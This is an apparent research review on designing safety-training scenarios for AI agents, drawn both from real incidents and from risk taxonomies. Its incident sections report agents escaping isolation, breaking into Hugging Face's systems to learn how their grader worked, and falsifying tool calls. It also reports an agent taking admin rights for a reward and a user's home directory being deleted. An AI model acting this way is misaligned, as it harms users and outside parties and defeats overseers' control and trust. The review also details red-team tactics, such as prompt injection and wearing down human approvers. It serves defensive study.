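Red teaming with planted text can't find every failure, and ordinary use can reveal some that it misses. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that employees were using for long-running tasks. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and it failed in ways the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, improved the model's alignment on long tasks and added monitoring of whole trajectories before restoring limited access.

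## Incident records as a source of scenarios

Employees found those failures in OpenAI's long-running model while doing ordinary work. Incidents in real use can give a developer things that a red team struggles to invent, such as quirky tools, vague user requests, and failures that nobody was looking for. OpenAI already feeds attacks seen in real use into its loop for Atlas, but many incidents involve no attacker, and the records that reach developers are often poor.

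In July 2026, users reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files and databases. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), a public incident monitor entry whose summary an AI system wrote from news coverage, attributes the losses to the model misinterpreting users' instructions and permissions. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports OpenAI's explanation for a handful of cases. According to OpenAI, the model had full access to the computer and tried to reuse the setting that stores the location of the user's home directory to point to a temporary folder. It then deleted the home directory by mistake.

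The first account suggests training scenarios about asking permission, and the second suggests scenarios about checking what a delete command will remove. A third case may have a different cause. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* reports that the agent cleared a user's database tables by running destructive tests. None of the three accounts gives the number of sessions in which nothing went wrong, so nobody outside OpenAI can work out how often such failures happen.

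### What an investigation has to establish

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods for investigating accidents in fields such as aviation. It sorts the causes of incidents into three kinds. System factors, such as the training data and the system prompt, stay the same across uses. Contextual factors, such as an unclear request, a faulty tool or a malicious web page, are specific to one case. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or carrying out an action, and the term doesn't imply a human-like mind.

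The table applies this scheme to the home-directory deletion. OpenAI has described the second and third causes, while the first is only a possibility.

| Kind of factor | Possible cause | Record that would help to confirm it | Scenarios it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Training rewarded finishing the job without stopping to check | Change logs for the training and the system prompt | Long tasks in which the agent should pause and ask |
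| Contextual | Full access to the computer, with no sandbox | The agent's permissions and the state of the files | The same task under several permission settings |
| Cognitive | The agent deleted a different folder from the one it intended | The exact commands and the model's reasoning | Clean-up jobs in which a folder's name is misleading |

All three could be true at once, since Ezell and colleagues treat an incident as the end of a chain of causes. Their scheme produces hypotheses, but testing one requires the kind of replication Wang and colleagues carried out, with the exact model version and settings and sometimes access to the model's internals.

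Ezell and colleagues use EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, to show how much is missing from public records. A malicious email could make the assistant reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. The public advisories don't show whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for the user's request or recognised that it came from someone else and obeyed anyway. A developer would need scenarios about telling sources apart in the first case, and about which source has authority in the second. The model's stated reasoning might settle the question, though it doesn't always match what produced the action.

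Developers hold most of these records, but not indefinitely. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI let some customers opt out of storage altogether. If a user reports a deletion six weeks after it happened, the log may no longer exist.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In a much better documented incident in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal cybersecurity test got out of an environment meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, asks a model to turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August.

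Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined an attack.

Many of these agents had tasks that they couldn't complete as instructed. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part.

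The two investigations disagree about what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to generate the expected answers. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they believed it would check how they had obtained each answer. OpenAI had not implemented that check. A scenario based on the first account would tempt the agent with an answer key, and one based on the second would tempt it to deceive its grader.

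Even this record has gaps. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts. Most were missing a small part, and in about 7% the agents had falsified some of their own tool calls. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although the same model had powered some of the attackers and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. The investigators did not study how the behaviour arose in training, so the only account of its origins comes from OpenAI.

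### What the training tasks had taught

OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to training tasks that were broken by accident. In one, the agent had to complete a spreadsheet using linked files, but it had no internet access. It tried to get around the block and failed. In another, the agent had to publish a post on a practice website with a specified time, but the interface offered no way to set one. The agent obtained administrator rights, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI reviewed the reasoning of past models and found that this kind of probing became more common during part of a training run that contributed to the research model.

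The unauthorised messaging has a similar history. OpenAI trains its models to share work through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases, agents without the tool left notes in shared infrastructure, often as a memory aid. Other agents found them and began collaborating there, and training then reinforced the habit. The overall rate of unauthorised messages stayed roughly level during the training run, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. OpenAI believes the habit generalised from training with the official tool.

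| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 April | First recorded file that an agent wrote to the shared software service |
| 12 May | First message asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service; around this time an internal team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the message board, but they advise that the test need not stop |
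| 5–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI rebuilds the service and closes the known routes |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 19 July | Another alert; OpenAI begins stopping the runs |

The runs stopped 90 days after the first recorded sign. That sign, a file written in April, probably meant little by itself, so the 54 days from late May and the 22 days from the June alert are fairer measures of how long OpenAI had usable evidence. The company accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

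The failed repair in early July is a clear case of reopening. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI thought it had fixed the problem and resumed training, but two days later the agents had rebuilt the message board by a completely different mechanism. The repair had closed particular routes without changing the model's tendency to look for such routes. The research model had also trained while the earlier board was available.

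### Repairing the rewards before adding scenarios

If training rewarded a behaviour, adding safety scenarios does not remove that reward. The model may learn to behave well in the scenarios and keep probing wherever probing is rewarded. Khursheed and colleagues saw something similar when rewards for harmful answers largely overrode a constitution the model had learned earlier.

A simple model shows what the repair has to achieve. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for any answer the grader accepts. Probing the infrastructure produces such an answer with probability $p$, a monitor catches the probing with probability $q$, and the penalty is then $c$. Stopping to report that the task seems impossible earns $r$. Reporting pays better than probing if

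$$r > p - qc$$

If reports earn nothing and nobody monitors the run, any chance $p$ of success makes probing worthwhile. With $p = 5\%$, a reward of $r = 0.1$ for an honest report would be enough to deter probing even without a monitor. But the grader may be unable to tell an impossible task from a hard one. If honest work solves a hard task with probability $s$, the agent will give up too early unless $r$ is below $s$. With $s = 20\%$, a reward of 0.1 still works. If a more capable model raises $p$ to 30% and $s$ stays the same, no reward can be both above $p$ and below $s$, so monitoring is needed. With a penalty of 1 for being caught, the monitor would have to catch more than a tenth of the probing.

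Broken tasks can become useful scenarios once the grader accepts an honest report of the problem, like the impossible tasks in Lv and colleagues' training mixture. OpenAI tries to repair faulty training tasks, but it can't guarantee that every task is solvable at the scale of its training runs, so it also needs rewards that discourage dishonest responses to unsolvable ones.

Its planned changes cover both the scenarios and the rewards:

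- In pretraining, OpenAI is adding material on agent safety, including unauthorised access and harm to third parties, and strengthening its filters for synthetic data that could reinforce bad behaviour.
- In reinforcement learning, it is adding reward models that penalise misaligned behaviour across its training workflows, along with more training data on actions that harm outsiders.
- In multi-agent training, it is expanding the scenarios so that agents learn to resist messages arriving through unverified channels.
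- It is also setting thresholds for when bad behaviour during a run requires immediate containment, a correction while training continues, or a correction before the next run.

The second change carries a known risk. Ezell and colleagues cite experiments in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide that reasoning. OpenAI doesn't specify whether its new reward models will score a model's private reasoning, which its monitors depend on.

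OpenAI then built an evaluation from the incident to test whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. On a broader sample of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The two measures differ, but the larger improvement on the incident-based test is what one would expect if some of the improvement were specific to the incident. OpenAI later revised Astra's system card to stress that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings.

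### Deleted files and overwritten edits

The deletions reported in July 2026 came after several rounds of training against a related failure. OpenAI had noticed that its Codex coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they found edits the user had made while the models were working. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the scenarios it built in response. During reinforcement learning, a simulated user made conflicting edits, and the agent earned a reward if it didn't undo them. OpenAI also changed the agent's standing instructions so that it would raise such conflicts with the user.

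OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives results for this test and for a harder one, in which the agent must undo its own changes after a long run and leave the user's work alone. The table combines these results with scores for two later models, taken from OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6. Scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Preserves user's work after a long run | Undoes its own changes perfectly |
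|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | not reported | not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | not reported | not reported |

The simulated edits cut GPT-5.3-Codex's failures on the first test from 24% to 12%, but the model did worse than its predecessor on long runs. GPT-5.4 improved on the long runs after OpenAI trained it on that kind of task, but it still often failed to preserve the user's work. As in Slutzky and colleagues' results, careful conduct learned on one kind of task carried over poorly to another.

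The fall from 0.88 to 0.83 is harder to interpret because OpenAI tested earlier models with extra instructions to be cautious, then removed those instructions for GPT-5.6 and relied on training. The earlier scores therefore reflect the instructions as well as the model. On a combined measure that also requires the agent to complete the task correctly, GPT-5.5 and Sol both scored 0.44.

The home-directory deletion falls outside the family of scenarios OpenAI had trained on, because it can happen without a conflicting edit. Defining the failure as destroying data the agent didn't create, rather than as undoing a user's changes, would have covered this deletion and given developers a reason to include misnamed folders and live databases. OpenAI first responded by steering users towards safer permission settings and adding safeguards. In a later test of workplace tasks with risks such as data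 deletion, OpenAI found that Astra caused 89% fewer unintended outcomes than Sol. The test covers a broader range of harms than the original scenarios, but the figure doesn't isolate the effect of training against deletions.

### Who fills the lists

A developer can also look for scenarios in other companies' incidents. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, compiled by the evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases in which an agent knowingly acted against its user's intentions. METR scores each case for deception and for overreach, meaning how far the agent went beyond its task. Twenty-five cases involve both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even if the user had looked more closely.

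Eighteen of the cases come from METR's own tests, where staff picked the most interesting examples from more than 100 cheating solutions. Two come from companies that shared them anonymously. The other 24 come from a language model's search of public documents, and 21 of these appear in Anthropic's system cards. That probably reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how often its models misbehave. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

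These choices make the list useful for finding scenario families but poor for estimating how common they are. Selecting interesting cases distorts the counts of families seen once or twice, and the species estimates depend on those counts. The list also leaves out honest mistakes, so the home-directory deletion wouldn't qualify if OpenAI's explanation is right. METR excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, which removes most honeypots.

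### Replaying real conversations

Since December 2025, OpenAI has published work on a method that supplies some of what incident records lack. It takes recent conversations from real use, removes the model's last reply, has a new model write a replacement, and grades the result automatically. OpenAI prefers this to ordinary tests because those tend to reflect failures that developers already have in mind, and because models increasingly recognise them as tests. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) argues that the method's coverage depends largely on replaying enough conversations and having an auditor sensitive enough to spot failures.

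Replays can turn up failures that a red team would be unlikely to write a test for. For example, early work found that GPT-5.1 Thinking sometimes used a calculator tool to avoid giving citations. Replays can also predict how rates of bad behaviour will change between models. In a study of GPT-5.4, OpenAI looked at categories of bad behaviour whose real rate had changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Replays predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts.

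For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports a median error factor of 1.2, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically be estimated at about 8 to 12. But that figure compares replays of GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.5's own record in use, so it measures how accurately the replays reproduce a model's behavior in use, not how well they predict a new model's. OpenAI couldn't check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the method too much.

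Before GPT-5.6 came out, simulations on the company's internal coding traffic also indicated that Sol would take actions users would strongly object to, such as deleting data, more often than GPT-5.5. The reports of lost files followed within days of the release. The simulations correctly predicted the direction of the change, but an average rate doesn't show how bad the worst cases will be.

Finding rare failures this way also takes many replays. By the rule of three, a failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations requires about 300,000. OpenAI's simulation of ChatGPT traffic for GPT-5.6 also left out conversations with images and users who hadn't allowed their data to be used for improving models. Researchers elsewhere don't have such traffic, and OpenAI cautions that older public collections may not reveal the same failures, since volunteers may have held back sensitive chats and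 people now use AI differently. A company's own logs also become outdated, though to a lesser degree, because people use more capable models for new kinds of work.

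## Coverage from past failures compared with coverage from a taxonomy

Incident records, replayed conversations and red-team findings all begin with something an agent has already done. In taxonomy-first design, the developer begins with a classification of risks, tools and settings, and writes scenarios for every category, including those in which nothing has gone wrong yet. (Teaching principles, as Anthropic did with its advice data, is a third route to broad coverage.)

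### The case for each approach

One argument for a taxonomy is that developers can train agents against a failure, such as mis-setting a medical device, before it happens. *Automating Safety Enhancement for LLM-based Agents with Synthetic Risk Scenarios* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites as an advantage of simulated scenarios that developers no longer need to collect dangerous data from real use. A taxonomy also makes gaps visible. If a developer has 400 scenarios about email and none about payments, a grid of categories will have an empty row for payments, a gap that a collection of incident reports would not show.

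*AgentDoG* (2026), from Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, adds that informal lists of risks tend to cover a few familiar cases and miss others, such as a tool whose description contains malicious instructions. By sampling from a taxonomy, developers can deliberately produce examples of each category.

Past failures can include cases that nobody thought of in advance. A taxonomy probably wouldn't have had a category for the home-directory deletion or for the message board that OpenAI's agents improvised. Past failures also show that a current model makes the mistake, whereas a scenario written from a taxonomy may train the agent against an error it would never have made.

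*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) makes a related argument about testing. Models, products and attacks keep changing, so a fixed set of prompts measures the risks people knew about when they wrote it.

### Classifying a failure by source, behaviour and harm

AgentDoG's taxonomy classifies a failure by where the risk came from, what the agent did wrong, and what harm followed. Many earlier lists mix these categories, for example by putting "prompt injection" beside "unauthorised access". An injection is a source of risk and unauthorised access is one of its possible results, so the same incident can fall under both.

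The taxonomy has 8 sources, 14 failure modes and 10 harms. Three failures from earlier sections would fit roughly as follows.

| Failure | Source | Failure mode | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resignation email | Indirect prompt injection | Unconfirmed or over-privileged action | Reputational and interpersonal |
| Deleted home directory | The agent's own error | Improper tool use, wrong parameters | Security and system integrity |
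| Blackmail of an executive | The agent's own error | Harmful or offensive content, which includes threats | Psychological and emotional |

None of the ten harms is data loss, so system integrity is the nearest match for the deletion. Six of the eight sources involve something malicious, such as a hostile user or a corrupted tool, and only one covers failures that start with the agent itself. A developer who samples the sources evenly will therefore devote about an eighth of the scenarios to the agent's own errors, whatever share of real incidents those errors cause.

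AgentDoG's pipeline starts each trajectory by drawing one category at random from each dimension, setting whether the agent will handle the risk safely, and picking candidate tools from a library of about 10,000. A planning model then writes a multi-step task and marks the point where the risk enters. Other models follow this plan, playing the user, the tools and the agent. Automatic checks discard runs with broken tool calls or with events that don't match the labels, and about 52% of runs pass.

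The agent in these trajectories fails because the plan scripts the failure. That is acceptable for AgentDoG, which trains a guard model to judge finished trajectories. The trajectories would be a weaker basis for training an agent, since there may be no real model that tends to make the scripted mistakes.

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same taxonomy to build a test for such guards. The test has 1,000 trajectories, many of them in pairs that share a task but differ in whether the agent avoids the risk. In some, a hazard planted early takes effect only several turns later. Qwen3-4B caught 15% of the unsafe trajectories before AgentDoG's training and 89% afterwards. Its overall accuracy rose only from 55.7% to 64.0%, because it also flagged many more safe trajectories. The published precision and recall imply that it flagged about 4% of the safe trajectories before training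 and about 60% afterwards.

### AutoSafe: training an agent from a list of harms

Zhou, Wang and colleagues trained agents instead of guards, using a method called AutoSafe (also called SafeAgent). Its threat model has three parts: a risk outcome $O$, such as a privacy leak; a trigger $T$, the unsafe action that causes that outcome; and a risk scenario $S$, the user's instruction and the history that lead the agent to that action.

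The pipeline starts with ten risk outcomes and pairs each with groups of tools that could produce it. For example, a terminal and a Twitter tool could together publish a private file. For each pair, a language model writes an ordinary, ambiguous or malicious user instruction. An agent then attempts the task while another model invents the tool results. An evaluator checks each action, and when the agent proposes an unsafe one, the pipeline stops and saves everything up to that point as a risk scenario.

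Next, a reflector model explains what was wrong with the action, and the agent revises it until the evaluator accepts the new version or the attempts run out. The final step is ordinary fine-tuning on the pairs of risk scenario and safe action. FATE, the self-repair loop described earlier, is similar, but it rewrites whole runs and scores them on usefulness as well as safety.

AutoSafe is therefore only partly taxonomy-first. It uses a list of outcomes to choose where to look for failures, but it adds a scenario to the training set only if an agent failed in it, at least in simulation.

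Zhou, Wang and colleagues trained four open models, starting from 500 generated instructions. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each model's next action was safe. ToolEmu is 50 scenarios built from an earlier benchmark's tasks, and SEDA is 50 scenarios from AutoSafe's own pipeline. The last pair of columns covers 32 risky tasks that people collected using terminal commands on real systems.

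| Model | ToolEmu before | After | SEDA before | After | Real commands before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.0 | 58.0 | 12.0 | 62.0 | 31.3 | 62.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20.0 | 64.0 | 16.3 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.0 | 74.0 | 20.0 | 68.0 | 28.1 | 59.4 |
| GLM-4 9B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 26.5 | 76.0 | 46.9 | 71.9 |

The average gain was 49 percentage points on the pipeline's own scenarios, 42 on ToolEmu and 29 on the real commands. The improvement outside the simulation is sizeable, but the models improved most on simulated risks like those they were trained on. The real-command test is also small. Llama 3.1 8B went from 10 safe results out of 32 to 20.

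Zhou, Wang and colleagues left two of the ten risk types out of training and tested the model on those two. It improved by 28% over the untrained model and finished only 2.3% to 3.6% behind a model trained on all ten. Omitting a category from a taxonomy may therefore do little harm if that category resembles the others. But the omitted risks came from the same generator, with the same simulated tools and the same evaluator, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a taxonomy misses something less familiar.

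The evaluator is another weak point. GPT-4o simulated the tool results, criticised the unsafe actions and judged the corrected ones. Its safety judgements agreed moderately with people's, scoring 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, while people's agreement with each other scored 0.63. The share of runs that met the user's request rose for all four models, but this reported gain in usefulness is hard to interpret because some test requests are malicious, and completing those would be a failure.

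Low cost is a strong argument for generated scenarios. Each unsafe scenario cost about ten cents and took a minute to generate. Zhou, Wang and colleagues estimate that a person needs about 0.3 hours per scenario, which costs $6 to $7.50 at $20 to $25 an hour.

### What a full grid misses

Suppose a developer plans scenarios along three dimensions: five places where a hazard can enter, six things the agent can do wrong, and four kinds of harm. That gives 5 × 6 × 4 = 120 combinations. Writing ten scenarios for each combination would produce 1,200 scenarios and cost about $120 at AutoSafe's prices.

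But in every one of those scenarios, the hazard takes effect soon after the agent encounters it, because nobody thought to vary the timing. In real use, an instruction could also take effect much later in the run, or in a later session after the agent has saved it to memory. With all three timings included, the space has 360 cells, and the developer has filled a third of them. Ten thousand more scenarios from the same grid would not raise that share. If the grid also lacks another dimension with three values, the share falls to a ninth.

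Suppose the developer instead collects 50 real failures. Twenty fall into one cell, and 12, eight and five fall into three others. Three more land in separate cells, and the last two fit nowhere because both involve an instruction saved to memory. The 50 failures cover seven of the 120 cells, or about 6%, whereas 50 failures scattered at random would have covered about 41. But the developer learns from the two that fit nowhere that the grid lacks a dimension, which the 1,200 planned scenarios could not have revealed.

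*OpenART Arena* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that missing dimensions matter in practice. It plans coverage by kind of work instead of kind of risk, using 50 domains drawn from O*NET, a US database of occupations, and from existing agent benchmarks. For each starting idea, a planning model chooses from more than 500,000 tools and skills, then builds a workflow, a working environment and an evaluator. The scenario enters the collection only if everything runs and the evaluator correctly separates a known safe outcome from a known unsafe one. More than 10,000 scenarios passed, and a human audit found 99.3% of sampled evaluators correct.

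These scenarios need a median of 97 tool calls, compared with 15 in an earlier red-teaming benchmark called DTap. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared an attacker that changed only the instructions the agent read with one that could also change files, tools, memory and plans over several rounds. The second attacker's advantage was 1.8% to 2.7% in the simplest environments and about 17% in the most complex ones. A grid of short scenarios would therefore have given little reason to test the broader attack.

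The agent program, meaning the software around the model, explained a further 7.6% of the variation in attack success across 15 programs, after allowing for the underlying model and the agent's success at ordinary tasks. Many safety taxonomies, including AgentDoG's, have no dimension for the agent program.

### A forecast and its revision

Microsoft has revised its taxonomy of agent failures in the light of experience. Its AI Red Team published the original version in April 2025, based mostly on interviews, threat modelling with other companies and some early operational work. It was an attempt to say what would go wrong with a technology that few organisations had yet deployed. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* describes the revision after twelve months of attacking real deployments. The red team's findings confirmed some of the predictions and falsified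 others, though Microsoft's announcement doesn't list which ones. They also led to seven new categories:

- compromised plugins, prompt templates and other components from outside suppliers;
- hijacking of the agent's goal by instructions that seem to serve the task;
- a compromised agent claiming false identity or permissions to another agent;
- visual attacks on agents that use a graphical interface, such as text too small for people to read;
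- information planted early in a session that biases later steps;
- abuse of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools;
- disclosure of the agent's tools and internal design, which helps an attacker plan the next step.

Overall, the original taxonomy anticipated failures better than the number of additions suggests. It already included the failure that Microsoft's red team exploited most consistently, which was getting past human approval, for example by tiring people out with requests or by splitting a dangerous action into harmless-looking steps. It also included prompt injection through outside content and attacks that poison an agent's memory, both of which the team saw often.

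Some of the omissions came from changes in technology. MCP became the usual way to connect tools after the first version appeared, and agents that operate a screen moved from research into products. Even a careful team could not have listed every attack on this software in April 2025, when it barely existed. Other additions divided an existing category more finely. For instance, Microsoft had covered agent takeover but hadn't distinguished it from the subtler redirection of an agent's goal.

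An existing category can still leave a gap in testing. AgentDoG's definition of indirect prompt injection mentions screenshots, so Microsoft's visual attacks would fit there. But a developer with a hundred malicious emails in that category would count it as full without having tested any screenshots. By contrast, a dishonest fellow agent has no obvious place among AgentDoG's eight sources.

Red-team findings are also only one kind of experience. Microsoft's team was looking for attacks, so the revision barely covers honest mistakes such as the deletions of July 2026.

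### What happens when the search follows failures

A search guided by past failures tends to return to them. CART, which stands for closed-loop adaptive red teaming, starts from a taxonomy of 12 risk categories and 9 capabilities and uses its findings to decide where to look next. One model writes a test, the target responds and another model judges the result. The search tries every risk category in order at the start. After that, it draws a random number for each category $r$ from a distribution that depends on the results so far, and tests the category with the highest draw:

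$$\theta_r \sim \mathrm{Beta}(f_r + 1,\; n_r - f_r + 1)$$

Here $n_r$ is the number of tests in the category and $f_r$ the number of failures. If one category has failed four of its eight tests and another has passed its only test, a choice between the two picks the second 27% of the time, so uncertain categories still get tested. If the second has instead passed all ten of its tests, it is picked less than 1% of the time.

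Zhang, Lv and colleagues describe a run of 99 tests in which the opening pass found no weaknesses but the next test exposed one. Of the 87 tests after the opening pass, 58 went to two categories, leaving an average of about three further tests for each of the other ten. A category that passed all four of its tests could still have a true failure rate as high as 53%.

Zhang, Lv and colleagues compared adaptive search with static replay, which sends existing benchmark prompts to the target unchanged. Adaptive search found a higher failure rate for every target that had a baseline. With Kimi K2.6 as the target, replay produced failures in 0% to 5.5% of tests, depending on the judge, and adaptive search in 8.1% to 77%. The gap was largest for agents with tools, where replay found almost no failures.

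Following up past failures may not account for the whole difference, because CART also rewrites the prompts. A search that rewrote them at random might have found many of the same failures, and Zhang, Lv and colleagues leave that kind of comparison, with equal budgets, to future work. The failure rate also depended heavily on which model wrote the tests. Averaged over seven judges, it was 13% when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them and 58% when GPT-5.5 did. Because the search was targeted, these rates don't show how common the failures are in real use.

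The clustering is useful for training because it gives the developer many examples of a weakness the model really has. But a training set made only from such a run would contain very little about most of the taxonomy.

### Measuring coverage

Counting filled cells is the simplest measure of coverage, but it treats every cell alike and depends on how many categories the taxonomy's designers chose. ATBench has 497 unsafe trajectories, and AgentDoG's three dimensions allow 8 × 14 × 10 = 1,120 combinations, so the test can contain at most 44% of them, even though every category appears in it. Some of the missing combinations may be impossible, but nobody can tell which from the totals for each category.

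*SIRAJ* (Zhou, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) uses a more concrete measure, the number of distinct sequences of tool calls that the test cases for a given agent and risk category should lead to. Its generator first lists specific risk outcomes, such as leaking a password or a social security number. It then writes several cases for each outcome while looking at the earlier ones, and is told to choose a different route or a different kind of hazard. This gave 28.4 distinct sequences from 30 cases, compared with 15.6 when a model was asked for 30 cases one at a time without being shown the others.

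SIRAJ's main result is a gain of 2 to 2.5 times in the coverage of risk outcomes and tool sequences. The paper also compares the method with Agent-SafetyBench, a fixed benchmark that averages 5.8 distinct sequences per pair of agent and category. SIRAJ averages more, but most of the gap comes from its larger number of cases, 1,920 compared with 429. When both have 429 cases, SIRAJ's average drops to 6.6. The highest possible average at that size is about 6.7, because the cases are spread over 64 pairs, so the measure has almost no room to show a larger difference.

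Different sequences of tool calls don't always represent different failures. An agent could leak a password by email, chat message or calendar invitation, and all three sequences may come from the same underlying weakness. The agent also may not follow the planned sequence. In a check on attacks that succeeded, the agent followed the predicted sequence completely in about 63% of cases.

Coverage weighted by frequency and harm, mentioned in the opening section, can be written as a formula. Let $p_c$ be how often failures in cell $c$ occur and $h_c$ the harm each one does:

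$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\sum_{c \in \text{covered}} p_c h_c}{\sum_{c} p_c h_c}$$

Suppose the seven cells from the 50 mined failures account for 90% of all failures in use, so the mined scenarios cover 90% by frequency. Suppose also that one failure in a thousand comes from a cell nobody has seen and does a thousand units of harm, while every other failure does one unit. The unseen cell then causes more harm than the seven common cells together, and coverage weighted by harm is 45%.

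Logs are good for estimating $p_c$ in cells where failures are common. For a cell with no incidents, the developer must estimate both numbers by judgement, though estimates of undiscovered failures can put a limit on how much remains overall. This is the best reason to keep planned scenarios for rare disasters, even when all the logged failures are in other cells.

Any measure based on cells also depends on putting failures in the right cells, which is hard. On ATBench, GPT-5.4 correctly identified the source of the risk in 34% of unsafe trajectories, the harm in 30% and the failure mode in 13.5%. Random guessing among the 14 failure modes would give about 7%. AgentDoG, which was trained on these labels, reached 16.5% on failure modes. People also had trouble, and in a full audit five reviewers corrected 165 labels across 129 of the 497 unsafe trajectories. Part of the difficulty is that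 each trajectory gets only one label per dimension, even when several are plausible.

A developer who asks a model to sort incident reports into a taxonomy like this one will therefore get unreliable classifications. It would be safer to use dimensions that a program can read from the trajectory, such as the tool the agent called, the source of the text, the length of the run, and the number of steps between planting a hazard and its effect.

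### Combining them

One way to combine the approaches is to start with real cases and widen them. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), an early example for chatbots, collected jailbreak tactics from real users' conversations, partly by hand and partly with GPT-4, and used them to build a safety training set. *SafeSearch*, which covers agents that answer questions from web searches, starts with a handful of real incidents in which unreliable search results misled an agent, including two that its researchers observed themselves. It then generates 300 test cases across five risk categories, such as misinformation and prompt injection. The incidents establish the kind of hazard to test, and the categories keep the generated cases from all resembling those incidents.

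Another way is to expand the taxonomy. *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) keeps the three questions about source, behaviour and harm, but adds new categories under them for each new kind of agent. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) does this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Only the categories and the description of the setting change, while the pipeline stays the same, so results remain comparable across settings. However, a failure that needs a fourth question doesn't fit the taxonomy. ATBench already has this problem. Its delayed hazards vary in timing, which none of the three questions covers, so Li, Luo and colleagues had to add them through a separate procedure.

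A developer can also draw on both sources in every round, as Gu and colleagues do. Suppose the developer has the 120-cell grid, the 50 mined failures and money for 1,000 scenarios. Dividing the scenarios evenly gives each cell about eight, which is few for a known weakness. Dividing them in proportion to past failures gives 400 to a single cell and none to 113 others. The developer could instead write three for every cell, which takes 360, and divide the other 640 in proportion to past failures. The most common failure then gets 259 scenarios, and the two memory failures get about 26 between them, in cells added to the original grid.

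Three scenarios per cell won't teach the model much, but they can reveal failures. If the model fails in a cell that had no incidents, that cell gets higher priority in the next round. CART's opening pass serves the same purpose in testing. A single test per category is a very light check, though, and a developer who can generate scenarios for ten cents each has little reason to stop at one.

### The comparison nobody in this group has run

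None of these projects trained the same agent on two equally large sets of scenarios, one planned from a taxonomy and the other mined from failures. AutoSafe compared its training against safety prompts and against reflection before each action. AgentDoG trained guards, while SIRAJ and OpenART built tests. CART suggests turning its findings into training data, after careful review and with separate test cases, but doesn't do so.

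The closest result is Anthropic's comparison, in which advice conversations worked better than near-copies of the failure. But those near-copies all came from one kind of situation, so they don't represent a varied collection of real incidents well.

A fair experiment would use the same number of scenarios in both sets, the same model to write the target responses, and the same verifier to check them. Anthropic's experiments showed how much the quality of the target responses matters. The choice of test matters even more, because held-out cells from the taxonomy would favour the scenarios planned from it, while held-out examples of old incidents would favour the scenarios mined from past failures.

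A developer could build the mined set from failures before a certain date, write the taxonomy using only what people knew by then, and test both agents on failures discovered in the following six months. Microsoft's two taxonomies, a year apart, show roughly how such a test would look. To keep the comparison fair, the later failures should come from ordinary use and from a red team that has seen neither training set. Six months of failures would include few, if any, rare disasters, so the test would also need a separate set of severe scenarios, preferably written by people who did not help write the taxonomy.
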